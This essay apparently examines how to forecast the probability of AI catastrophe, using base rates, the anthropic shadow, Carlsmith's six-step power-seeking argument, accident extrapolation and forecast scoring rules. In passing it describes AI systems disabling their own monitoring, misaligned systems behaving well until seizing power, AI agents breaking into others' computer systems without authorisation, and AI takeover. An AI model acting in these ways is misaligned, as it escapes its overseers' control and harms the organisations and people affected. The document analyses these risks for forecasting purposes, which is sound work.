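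The agreement may be partly luck, since a 1,000-year period happens to include both events. Medicine has improved since the Black Death, but aeroplanes now spread diseases faster. Still, the history supports the idea that losing a tenth of humanity within a lifetime is unlikely but not absurd.

It is much less informative about the part AI would play. Wars usually end when one side gives in, and epidemics slow down as people become immune. An AI system that treated human survivors as an obstacle might not stop in either way. But germs have always spread among people, whereas nobody knows whether an AI system will ever have both the means and a reason to kill on that scale.

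Another approach is to treat AI as one more invention. Suppose a historian lists 50 inventions that changed the world, from the printing press to the internet, and finds that none of them killed a tenth of humanity within five years. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/52 chance of doing so, or about 2%. But someone who thinks only ten inventions have been as important as AI would get 1/12, or about 8%, and someone who counts 500 would get about 0.2%.

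This class helps counter the assumption that a powerful technology must end in disaster, but some of its outcomes aren't settled. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without a catastrophe, but they could still cause one, so it's too early to record them as a "no". AI also differs from most inventions, which do nothing until somebody uses them, because companies are building AI systems to plan and act with little supervision.

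A third group of cases is failed predictions that the world was about to end. Tim Tyler appealed to this record in a 2009 comment on p(doom), and the record does justify some suspicion of anyone who says that this time is different. If people predict doom in every generation, whatever the real danger, then another prediction is weak evidence that doom is coming. But it isn't evidence that doom is not coming, so you have to examine the danger directly.

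A list of past extinction predictions can only contain failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. The predictions also had different grounds. A date calculated from scripture has little in common with a warning from the people building AI, although they can also be wrong.

### Displacement by something more capable

People who are very worried about AI often look instead to what happened to other species when humans arrived. A common claim is that humans have raised extinction rates to 100 to 1,000 times the natural level, which is usually taken as one extinction per million species a year. At those rates, the average species has roughly a 1% to 10% chance of going extinct in a century. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, argue that the natural level is substantially lower than that. If so, humans would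 have multiplied the natural rate by more than the common claim suggests, but species would still be disappearing at the same speed now.

The average species may be the wrong comparison, because most species are small creatures that don't compete with people. Our closest relatives did much worse. Every other human species is extinct, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that our own lineage probably drove some of them out. Cattle, dogs and wheat, by contrast, have multiplied because people find them useful. This reference class can support almost any base rate, depending on whether humans facing AI would be more like beetles, Neanderthals or cattle.

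There are similar cases among human societies. European colonisers took control of many societies that had weaker weapons, and diseases they brought killed a large share of the population in the Americas. But many of the conquered peoples survived and some later regained independence, so these cases are better evidence about losing control than about extinction.

All these comparisons describe what happens after a more capable competitor appears, so at most they support a forecast conditional on one appearing. They also leave out that humans can design AI systems, test early versions and decide which ones to keep, none of which Neanderthals did with *Homo sapiens*. This is a reason for hope if humans do it well, but AI systems could also change much faster than any species, leaving less time to respond.

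### From a base rate to a forecast

Someone who finds several classes plausible can weight each one by how likely it is to be the right comparison. Say that a forecaster is 90% confident that AI is like other inventions, with a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and gives 10% to the idea that it is like a more capable species, with a 50% chance. The combined estimate is

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 50% = 6.8%.

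Most of the total comes from the comparison that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. With the same two figures, a weight of about 6% on the species comparison would give 5%, the LEAP experts' median for AI catastrophe by 2100. A weight of 48% would give 25%, the safety leaders' median, although they were also counting disempowerment. So the main question for many people may be how much weight to give the species comparison, and counting past events can't settle that.

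The natural extinction rate shouldn't go into this average. An asteroid and an AI system are separate dangers, so a forecaster who wants the total risk should add their probabilities, which gives a nearly exact answer when both are small.

Specific evidence then changes the estimate. The easiest way to calculate the change is to multiply the starting odds by how many times more likely the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. For example, a company might catch an AI system disabling its own monitoring. If that would certainly happen in a world heading for catastrophe, and would happen half the time in a safe one, the odds double, and a starting probability of 2% becomes 3.9%.

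The starting point therefore affects how much evidence a forecaster needs. Moving from 0.025% to 10% takes evidence about 440 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Moving from 2% to 10% takes evidence only about five times as likely. A forecaster who starts from the 300,000-year record and reaches 10% is claiming to know a great deal about AI. The 12% in the earlier table is already above 10%, so a forecaster who starts there needs no alarming evidence to justify a 10% forecast.

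It's easy to count the same evidence twice. Ten incidents with a common cause don't justify doubling the odds ten times, which would multiply them by 1,024. And a forecaster who chose the species comparison because AI is becoming so capable shouldn't raise the estimate again for the same reason.

The frequency of smaller AI accidents might provide a base rate, if it helps to predict larger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, argue that no reference class for human extinction caused by AI is good enough to guide policy.

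### Does survival distort the record?

None of these counts can include an event that wiped out humanity or the ancestors we needed, because nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that history therefore makes such events look rarer than they are. Ćirković introduced the basic model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

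In their main example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets without an eruption, which makes 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of the 550, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past, so an estimate based on that record seems to understate the true 50% chance by a factor of 5.5.

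In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance of surviving it, the factor is

(1 − P + PQ)/Q.

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in using history to estimate the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this to a well-known argument about particle colliders by the physicists Hut and Rees, who pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than any collider produces have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues reply that we could only have found ourselves on a planet that survived.

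The planets in the example all have the same eruption rate, and this hides a problem with the argument. People who are trying to estimate a rate don't know what kind of planet they live on. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50%, and 1,000 calm ones, where it is 10%. The chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%:

| What happened | Dangerous planets | Calm planets | Share that are dangerous |
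|---|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| An eruption, including planets where everyone died | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| An eruption that people survived | 50 | 10 | 83% |

In both groups, extinction removes nine-tenths of the planets that had eruptions, so the share of those planets that are dangerous stays the same. Survivors who find an old eruption should think it 83% likely that their planet is dangerous, and survivors who find none should think it 36% likely. They would get the same answers if they ignored the risk of extinction.

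Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the general version of this reply. Survivors on a dangerous planet tend to see too few eruptions, but being alive at all is evidence that the planet is calm, because fewer dangerous planets have survivors (550, against 910 calm ones, in the example). The two effects cancel out. In his view, the argument for the shadow leaves out the second effect, much as a doctor might read a test result without considering how common the disease is.

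Thomas also compares a person on Earth with an observer on Mars who would have been there whatever happened to us. The Martian can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly events are rare. The person on Earth has the same geological record, so it would be strange for the two to reach different conclusions.

The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the same point with Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random, knowing that one fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and live. Surviving is evidence that you picked the safer gun, so you have reason to keep it for a second round. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for players who switch. A reader objected that people can only observe worlds in which they exist, so they should take their existence for granted,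 but later withdrew the objection.

According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, the effect can still occur if we assume that there are very many inhabited planets and reason as though we were picked at random from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens, or why anyone should choose that group.

The *doomsday argument* uses a wider group, treating each of us as a random pick from everybody who will ever live. On this view, it would be surprising to find ourselves among the first hundred billion or so people if trillions were still to come, so humanity probably won't last long enough for them to be born. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to put the yearly risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%, which would mean at least a 14% chance by 2100. That figure is not based on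 any information about AI or any other particular danger. Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because it depends heavily on whom you count.

Thomas accepts that his reply rests on a disputed view of when people should match their beliefs to known chances. His reply still seems stronger than the opposing case, because the shadow appears only when people ignore part of their evidence or reason from a very particular group.

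Attempts to correct for the shadow haven't changed the estimates much. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long humans might have needed to become capable of studying their own past. In their simplest model, the correction raised the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow that development was. It became severe only if early development was almost impossible, which they found implausible. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the date Earth formed instead of relying on its survival. If cosmic disasters were frequent, observers would be unlikely to live on a planet that formed so late. This gave them a 95% limit of one disaster per 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets a stricter limit of one per 4.5 billion years simply by applying the rule of three to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang.

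For AI catastrophe, the anthropic shadow would make little difference even if it were real. An AI-caused disaster that killed a fifth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so the fact that none has been recorded is ordinary evidence. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by now had been 5%, and humanity would survive nine in ten such catastrophes, Ćirković and colleagues' formula implies that the record understates the risk by a factor of only 1.1. For AI-caused extinction, they would have to say that the past 70 years provide no evidence about the risk, while Thomas would say that they provide some. Even then, the evidence is weak because the record is so short.

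## Can the probability be built from causal steps or smaller accidents?

Forecasters have no useful record of AI catastrophes to count, but they can work from the possible causes. One method breaks the route to disaster into steps and multiplies their probabilities. Another starts with smaller accidents and estimates how much rarer the enormous ones should be. Engineers tried to calculate similar risks for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle, and their estimates can be compared with what happened afterwards.

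### Six steps to disempowerment

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known chain of steps for AI. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded research on AI risk. He estimated the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and that this will be an *existential catastrophe*, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His forecast could come true without anybody dying, because it is about disempowerment.

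He considers AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans. The table calls them "strategic AI". Each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns show the final probability if that step's probability alone were ten percentage points higher or lower.

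| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product | Total if 10 points higher | Total if 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
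| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (step at 100%) | 4.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note doesn't include new figures for the steps.

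The two 40% figures depend heavily on his judgement. He expects it to be very hard to build strategic AI that would never seek power in any situation. But he thinks testing would expose many dangerous systems before release, and lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity would discourage companies from deploying doubtful ones. On the fifth step, he notes that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, still far short of humanity losing control of its future.

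Changing one step by ten points has little effect on the overall probability, but changes in the same direction compound. If every step is ten points higher (with the last at 100%), the overall probability is 12.7%. If every step is ten points lower, it is 1.6%. So two people could each be within ten points of Carlsmith on every step and still differ by a factor of about eight overall. When he tried his own low and high values, he got about 1% and 40%. He adds that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

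### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the report, and twelve of them gave an overall probability. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also estimated the probability of each step before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, then raised it to about 4% after deciding he had set the fourth step too low, as he explained in the Alignment Newsletter.

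The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same chain in 2023. The next table compares their combined answers with those of four reviewers: the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
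| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Their figures multiply to a 42% chance that strategic AI will be feasible, tempting to build and hard to make safe, twice his 21%. But they thought this situation was far less likely to end in existential catastrophe, as their last three figures multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether people would respond in time and whether losing control would be an existential catastrophe.

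The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, but their overall answer was 1%. The two can differ because the first multiplies the group's combined answers for each step, while the second combines the members' overall answers.

Wallace's total is lower than Carlsmith's only because he doubts that anybody will build strategic AI by 2070. If somebody does, his other answers imply a 17% chance of disempowerment, compared with 8% for Carlsmith.

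Aschenbrenner gave the same answers as Carlsmith to three of the questions, but his total is ten times smaller. Thorstad's tiny total comes mostly from his 0.1% on the difficulty of alignment and his 0.5% on disempowerment. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He was one of the reviewers who worried that multiplying the probabilities of successive stages makes disasters look too unlikely.

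### Do chains of steps give answers that are too low?

Yudkowsky calls this problem the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His explanation, quoted in jefftk's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people tend to pick middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push any total towards zero by listing more steps. He adds that people overlook other routes to the same outcome, and that when they estimate a late step, they underestimate how much the earlier steps would have changed their minds had those steps happened.

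Yudkowsky's example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At even odds for each stage, Trump's chance was below 2%, but he won it. Anyone who saw him survive four stages should have concluded that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought and given him much better than even odds of surviving the fifth.

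Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, each of six steps has an 80% chance, and in the other each has a 20% chance. The average for a step is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The true chance of all six is

0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ = 13%,

because the steps tend to happen together. Once five have happened, we are almost certainly in the first kind of world, and the chance of the sixth is 80%.

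The steps in an AI catastrophe could easily be connected in this way. If developers deploy dangerous systems, they are probably bad at noticing danger, which would also make them slow to regain control. Carlsmith tried to make each probability conditional on the steps before it, but he accepts that he may still have underestimated how closely the steps are connected.

jefftk had used the method to estimate the chance that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death, and Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. jefftk replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had *wanted* the answer to be high. He also pointed out that businesses regularly use this method to predict how many people will go on to buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the final number. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic,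 though a business can check its estimates against thousands of customers.

The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates the development of misaligned goals from the pursuit of power, which Carlsmith treats together. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his own argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. This is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't affect the result, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

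Soares also used a shorter chain and got a much higher probability, about 77%. He gave an 85% chance to strategic AI by 2070, 95% to alignment being hard and 95% to catastrophe after that. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on a long chain of successes. If humanity had to get five things right and had an 80% chance with each, it would survive only 33% of the time.

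### Or too high?

Soares's approach can mislead in the other direction, by making the estimate too high. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this reverse fallacy, in which someone lists many separate ways for an event to happen and overestimates the chance of each. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of at least one. If the true figure for each route is 0.5%, which is hard to tell apart from 5% by intuition, the chance of at least one is about 5%.

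A detailed story can also make each step feel more likely than it is. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations that year. The second group gave the higher probability, though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the combined scenario easier to picture.

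Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument. He describes it as "a very specific way things could go" and suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it.

The two biases push in opposite directions, so neither tells us whether 5% is too high or too low. But they do suggest that a better chain would include how one event changes the chance of another. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, think that simple trees of failures may be too simplistic for AI, because technical, economic and political events affect one another. They encourage companies to try cross-impact analysis, in which experts also estimate these effects. The 1.6% in the example with two kinds of world lacks that information.

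More detail about the steps would also help. Chin (2025) writes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people discussing extinction rarely explain, step by step, how today's AI could become that dangerous. Chin draws pathways from a hazard to an event and then to its consequences, such as from an AI model with knowledge of biological weapons to the release of a germ and then to mass deaths. The pathways have no probabilities attached and are mainly useful for showing where somebody could intervene, whether the total probability is 1% or 10%.

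### Extrapolating from smaller accidents

The other method relies on a pattern in which large losses are rarer than small ones by a predictable amount, and it doesn't require an explanation of how the disaster happens. In this pattern, called a *power-law tail*, the chance that a loss exceeds some size x is proportional to x^(−α). If α (alpha) is 0.5, losses 100 times as large are 10 times as rare, and if α is 1, they are 100 times as rare. A small α therefore means that very large losses are relatively common.

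Wars have a small α. Aaron Clauset's 2018 study of wars between states from 1823 to 2003 implies a value of about 0.5 for battle deaths. Earlier work by Clauset and his colleagues implies about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks, so huge attacks are much rarer relative to small ones than huge wars are.

LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such events strike at random, a 62% chance of at least one means an average of −ln(1 − 0.62), or 0.97, events over the period. An AI catastrophe would have to kill about 800 million people, 16 million times as many as 50. Dividing 0.97 by 16 million to the power of α gives the expected number of catastrophes:

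| α | How many times rarer than the smaller event | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28 | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 145 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 16 million | 0.000006% |

The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 2%, which implies an α of about 0.23. That probability is around 80 times the one for α = 0.5, so the experts' answers imply a much heavier tail than the record of wars does.

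The wording of the smaller question may explain part of this. Forecasters who had cyberattacks in mind may have been thinking of the $100 billion rather than the 50 deaths. If we value a life at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. A catastrophe would then be only 80,000 times as large, and α would rise to about 0.34. But if we count only deaths, the financial clause makes the puzzle worse, because removing it would lower the 62% without changing the 2%, and the implied α would be even smaller.

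A better explanation is that an AI takeover is a different kind of event from an accident. Carlsmith compares AI that seeks power with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. AI systems that sought control might keep going until they had it, while an accident such as a plane crash ends on its own. The total risk would then be the sum of two separate risks. If, for example, ordinary accidents contributed 0.02% and takeovers 2%, even a perfect record of accidents would miss 99% of the total.

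Extrapolating from a power law also means assuming that nobody learns from the smaller disasters. Carlsmith thinks AI systems could well steal money or seize infrastructure, and that people could contain the damage and respond with product recalls, laws and international agreements. If he and the LEAP forecasters who expect the same are right, very large disasters will be rarer than the curve predicts. But Carlsmith also says this response could fail, because AI might improve too quickly for people to react, safer systems might cost more than dangerous ones, and some misaligned systems might behave well for years until seizing power was worth the risk.

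### Are the 2026 break-ins precursors?

In 2026, AI agents that companies were testing entered other organisations' real computer systems without authorisation. It may be a mistake to treat these incidents as the low end of a range of severity that extends to takeover.

Nuclear engineers define a precursor more strictly, as an event that completes some of the steps towards a serious accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. They found the problem after about 20 minutes, and because the reactor was running at only 9% power, there was no serious damage. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

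The American nuclear regulator now estimates the chance that each such incident would have damaged the core. Adding up these chances gives a rate of serious accidents even in years when none happens. For example, ten incidents with a 1 in 1,000 chance each imply about a 1% chance of a serious accident that year.

To do this for the AI break-ins, we would need to know how likely each one was to end in catastrophe. A few dozen such incidents would be alarming if the chance was 1 in 1,000, but would hardly affect the forecast if it was 1 in a billion. The regulator can work out this chance for a reactor because it knows which valves and pumps still had to fail. Nobody has a comparable diagram of the steps that lead to AI takeover.

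The incidents are clearly precursors of damaging cyberattacks, because an agent that breaks into one company's systems by mistake could break into a hospital's. The case for treating them as precursors of takeover is weaker. They show that capable agents will sometimes cross limits people meant them to respect, and that developers will run such agents without fully containing them. Anyone who doubted either should now be more worried. But the agents were apparently pursuing the tasks they had been set. Taking over would also require AI systems to keep their access while people tried to remove them, gain far more resources and keep those resources permanently. The break-ins provide little evidence about those later steps, on which the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most.

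### When the calculation is wrong

A calculated probability applies only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple way to include the chance that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

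Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possible flaw adds a one in a million chance of disaster, which is 1,000 times the calculated risk. Doing the arithmetic more precisely would be pointless, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

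Experts do make mistakes of this kind. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would be inert.

Thorstad's 0.00002% is the sort of estimate that this formula changes most. Someone who is 95% confident in his analysis, and would otherwise put the risk at 2%, should believe

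0.95 × 0.00002% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.1%,

about 5,000 times his figure. For larger estimates, the correction can go either way. A person who is 70% confident in Carlsmith's 5% would end up at 3.8% if their alternative is 1%, and at 9.5% if it is 20%. The formula can't supply that alternative, so it has to come from a base rate or somebody's judgement.

Nuclear reactors provide a test of the method. In 1975, the American government's Reactor Safety Study multiplied probabilities along trees of possible failures, much as in Carlsmith's chain, and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now operated for roughly 20,000 years in total, so we would expect about one meltdown. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have melted five cores.

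If the study's rate were right everywhere, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents, so this isn't a terrible result. The study also examined only two American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different. But such trees can miss shared causes of failure. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out the backup power for three operating reactors, which would look almost impossible in a tree that treats each generator's failure as independent. In 1978, a review panel concluded that the study greatly understated its margin of error. The study was more useful as a guide to weak points, because it had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, and both played a part at Three Mile Island.

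The official estimate for the Space Shuttle was much further off. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. That rate was nearly 1,500 times the managers' estimate. Hot gas had damaged the seals on *Challenger*'s type of booster rocket on earlier flights, but the managers treated each safe return as a sign that the damage was tolerable.

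If the managers had been 90% confident in their own figure and given the other 10% to the engineers' figure, they would have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, which is much closer to the truth.

The engineers had data from test firings and earlier rockets, and the reactor study could use records of how often pumps and valves fail. There are no such records for Carlsmith's steps. He and the superforecasters disagree most about whether people would regain control after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, and there are no past cases from which to estimate this.

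## Can a forecast be scored before its event happens?

We can't use past cases to settle whether Carlsmith or the superforecasters gave better probabilities for his six steps. Knowing which of them forecasts better would help, and normally we would judge that from their records. But a record on rare events takes so long to build that psychologists and statisticians have looked for ways to judge forecasts before anybody knows the outcome.

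### Scores at low probabilities

Suppose Anna gives an AI catastrophe in the next ten years a 10% chance, Ben gives it 0.4%, and you trust them equally. If no catastrophe happens in that time, Anna gave that result a probability of 90% and Ben gave it 99.6%. The odds in Ben's favour rise from even to 0.996/0.90, or about 1.11 to 1.

Someone who wanted odds of 20 to 1 before siding with Ben would need about 30 questions like this, all ending without a catastrophe. If the two forecasts were 2% and 0.2%, they would need about 165. The questions also have to be independent. Asking the same question about 30 decades would take 300 years, and 30 different AI disasters within one decade would probably share causes, so they would count as far fewer than 30 independent questions.

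Nobody has 30 independent questions about AI catastrophe, but with that many, the test would work quite well in both directions. If Anna's 10% were right for all of them, there would be a 96% chance of at least one event, and each event would multiply the odds in her favour by 25.

If the catastrophe does happen, the penalty depends heavily on the scoring rule. As before, lower scores are better:

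| Stated chance | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Anna) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 0.4% (Ben) | 0.00002 | 0.992 | 0.004 | 5.5 |
| 1 in a million | Almost 0 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

If a catastrophe happened, Ben's Brier score would be almost the same as that of someone who gave it a one-in-a-million chance, although Ben's probability was 4,000 times as high. Their logarithmic scores would differ by more than Ben's and Anna's.

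The Brier score can even favour a forecaster who calls the event impossible. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that a forecast of 0% has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance is 2%, 0% beats 5%. The paper suggests that the logarithmic score may suit alarm systems better, because overconfidence in them can lead to deaths. The same reasoning seems to apply to forecasts of AI catastrophe, though under the logarithmic score one surprising event can outweigh years of good forecasts.

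### Ten thousand questions at once

Unlike people who forecast AI catastrophe, earthquake forecasters can ask thousands of similar questions at once. They divide a map into small squares and give the probability that each will have an earthquake of a certain size within, say, five years. The question for each square is yes-or-no, like whether an AI catastrophe will happen by 2050.

Serafini and colleagues calculated how often results from 10,000 such squares would show which of two forecasts was better. One forecast gave every square a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, similar to an estimate for the area around the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before its 2009 earthquake. The other gave every square a third of that chance. The first forecast implies about ten squares with earthquakes and the second about three.

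| True chance per square | Scoring rule | No verdict | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | Logarithmic | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.033% | Brier or logarithmic | 85% | 15% | Almost never |

So even after 10,000 answers, the usual result is that nobody can say which forecast was better.

Comparing odds, as with Anna and Ben, makes the evidence look more decisive because it assumes that one of the two forecasts is exactly right. On that assumption, ten earthquakes would favour the higher forecast by about 75 to 1. Serafini and colleagues allow the true rate to be anything and ask only which forecast is closer to it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe need this stricter test, since Anna and Ben could easily both be wrong. The totals of 30 and 165 questions are therefore best cases.

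Serafini and colleagues also found that the *parimutuel gambling score*, which earthquake researchers had used to rank their models, is not proper when there are three or more competitors. The score works like a betting pool. Forecasters win points if they gave the actual result more probability than the average competitor did, and wins and losses add up to zero. If the true chance is 2% and two rivals both say 5%, a forecaster expects to win about a third more points by saying 0% than by saying 2%. An AI forecasting contest that ranked people against the average forecast could reward the same kind of exaggeration.

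### Judging only the disasters

After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how the public saw unusual foresight in economists who had warned of the 2008 financial crisis. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists were later cleared.

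This way of judging rewards people who always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated three forecasters and 10,000 outcomes that varied around an average of zero. The first forecaster used the available information as well as possible, and the second always predicted the long-run average. The third, the "extremist", added 2.5 to the first one's forecast, which usually made the result far too high.

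| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but looks best to anyone who checks only the extreme outcomes. The same thing happened when the forecasters gave a full probability distribution instead of a single number.

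The simulation used numerical outcomes, but yes-or-no questions have the same problem. If people score forecasts only when the event happens, a forecast of 100% always scores best. Extinction questions have the opposite bias and reward a forecast of 0%, as section 4 explained. Many people would survive a smaller AI disaster and could look back at old forecasts. An honest forecaster who had said 10% might then look complacent next to somebody who had predicted disaster every year.

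For forecasts of whole distributions, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that give more weight to extreme values but still count every case. One such rule calculates a Brier score for the forecast probability of staying below each of many thresholds, such as 1,000 deaths or 1 million deaths. It then adds up the scores for the high thresholds only. Years with no disaster still count, so they worsen the score of a forecaster who always predicts calamity. In the simulation, the best-informed forecaster ranked first under this rule and the extremist ranked last.

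However, these weighted rules were not necessarily better at telling good forecasts from bad ones. In another of the simulations, the ordinary logarithmic score did at least as well, even when the focus was on extreme outcomes.

### The far end of the distribution

A more basic limit applies to forecasts that cover every possible size of disaster. The *tail* of such a forecast is the part that covers the most extreme outcomes. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish a forecast with the right tail from one with a badly wrong tail.

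Their proof works by mixing two distributions. Call the true distribution G and one with a much heavier tail F. A forecaster who puts a small weight λ on F states

λF + (1 − λ)G.

As λ shrinks, her expected score gets as close as you like to the score for the truth. But however small λ is, the most extreme part of her forecast still comes from F.

For example, suppose the true chance of AI accidents killing more than 800 million people next year is one in a trillion, and the chance under F is 1%. With a weight of 1 in 1,000 on F, the forecaster gives this disaster a chance of about 1 in 100,000, which is 10 million times too high. Yet none of her probabilities, for any number of deaths, is wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points, so her expected Brier scores are almost perfect.

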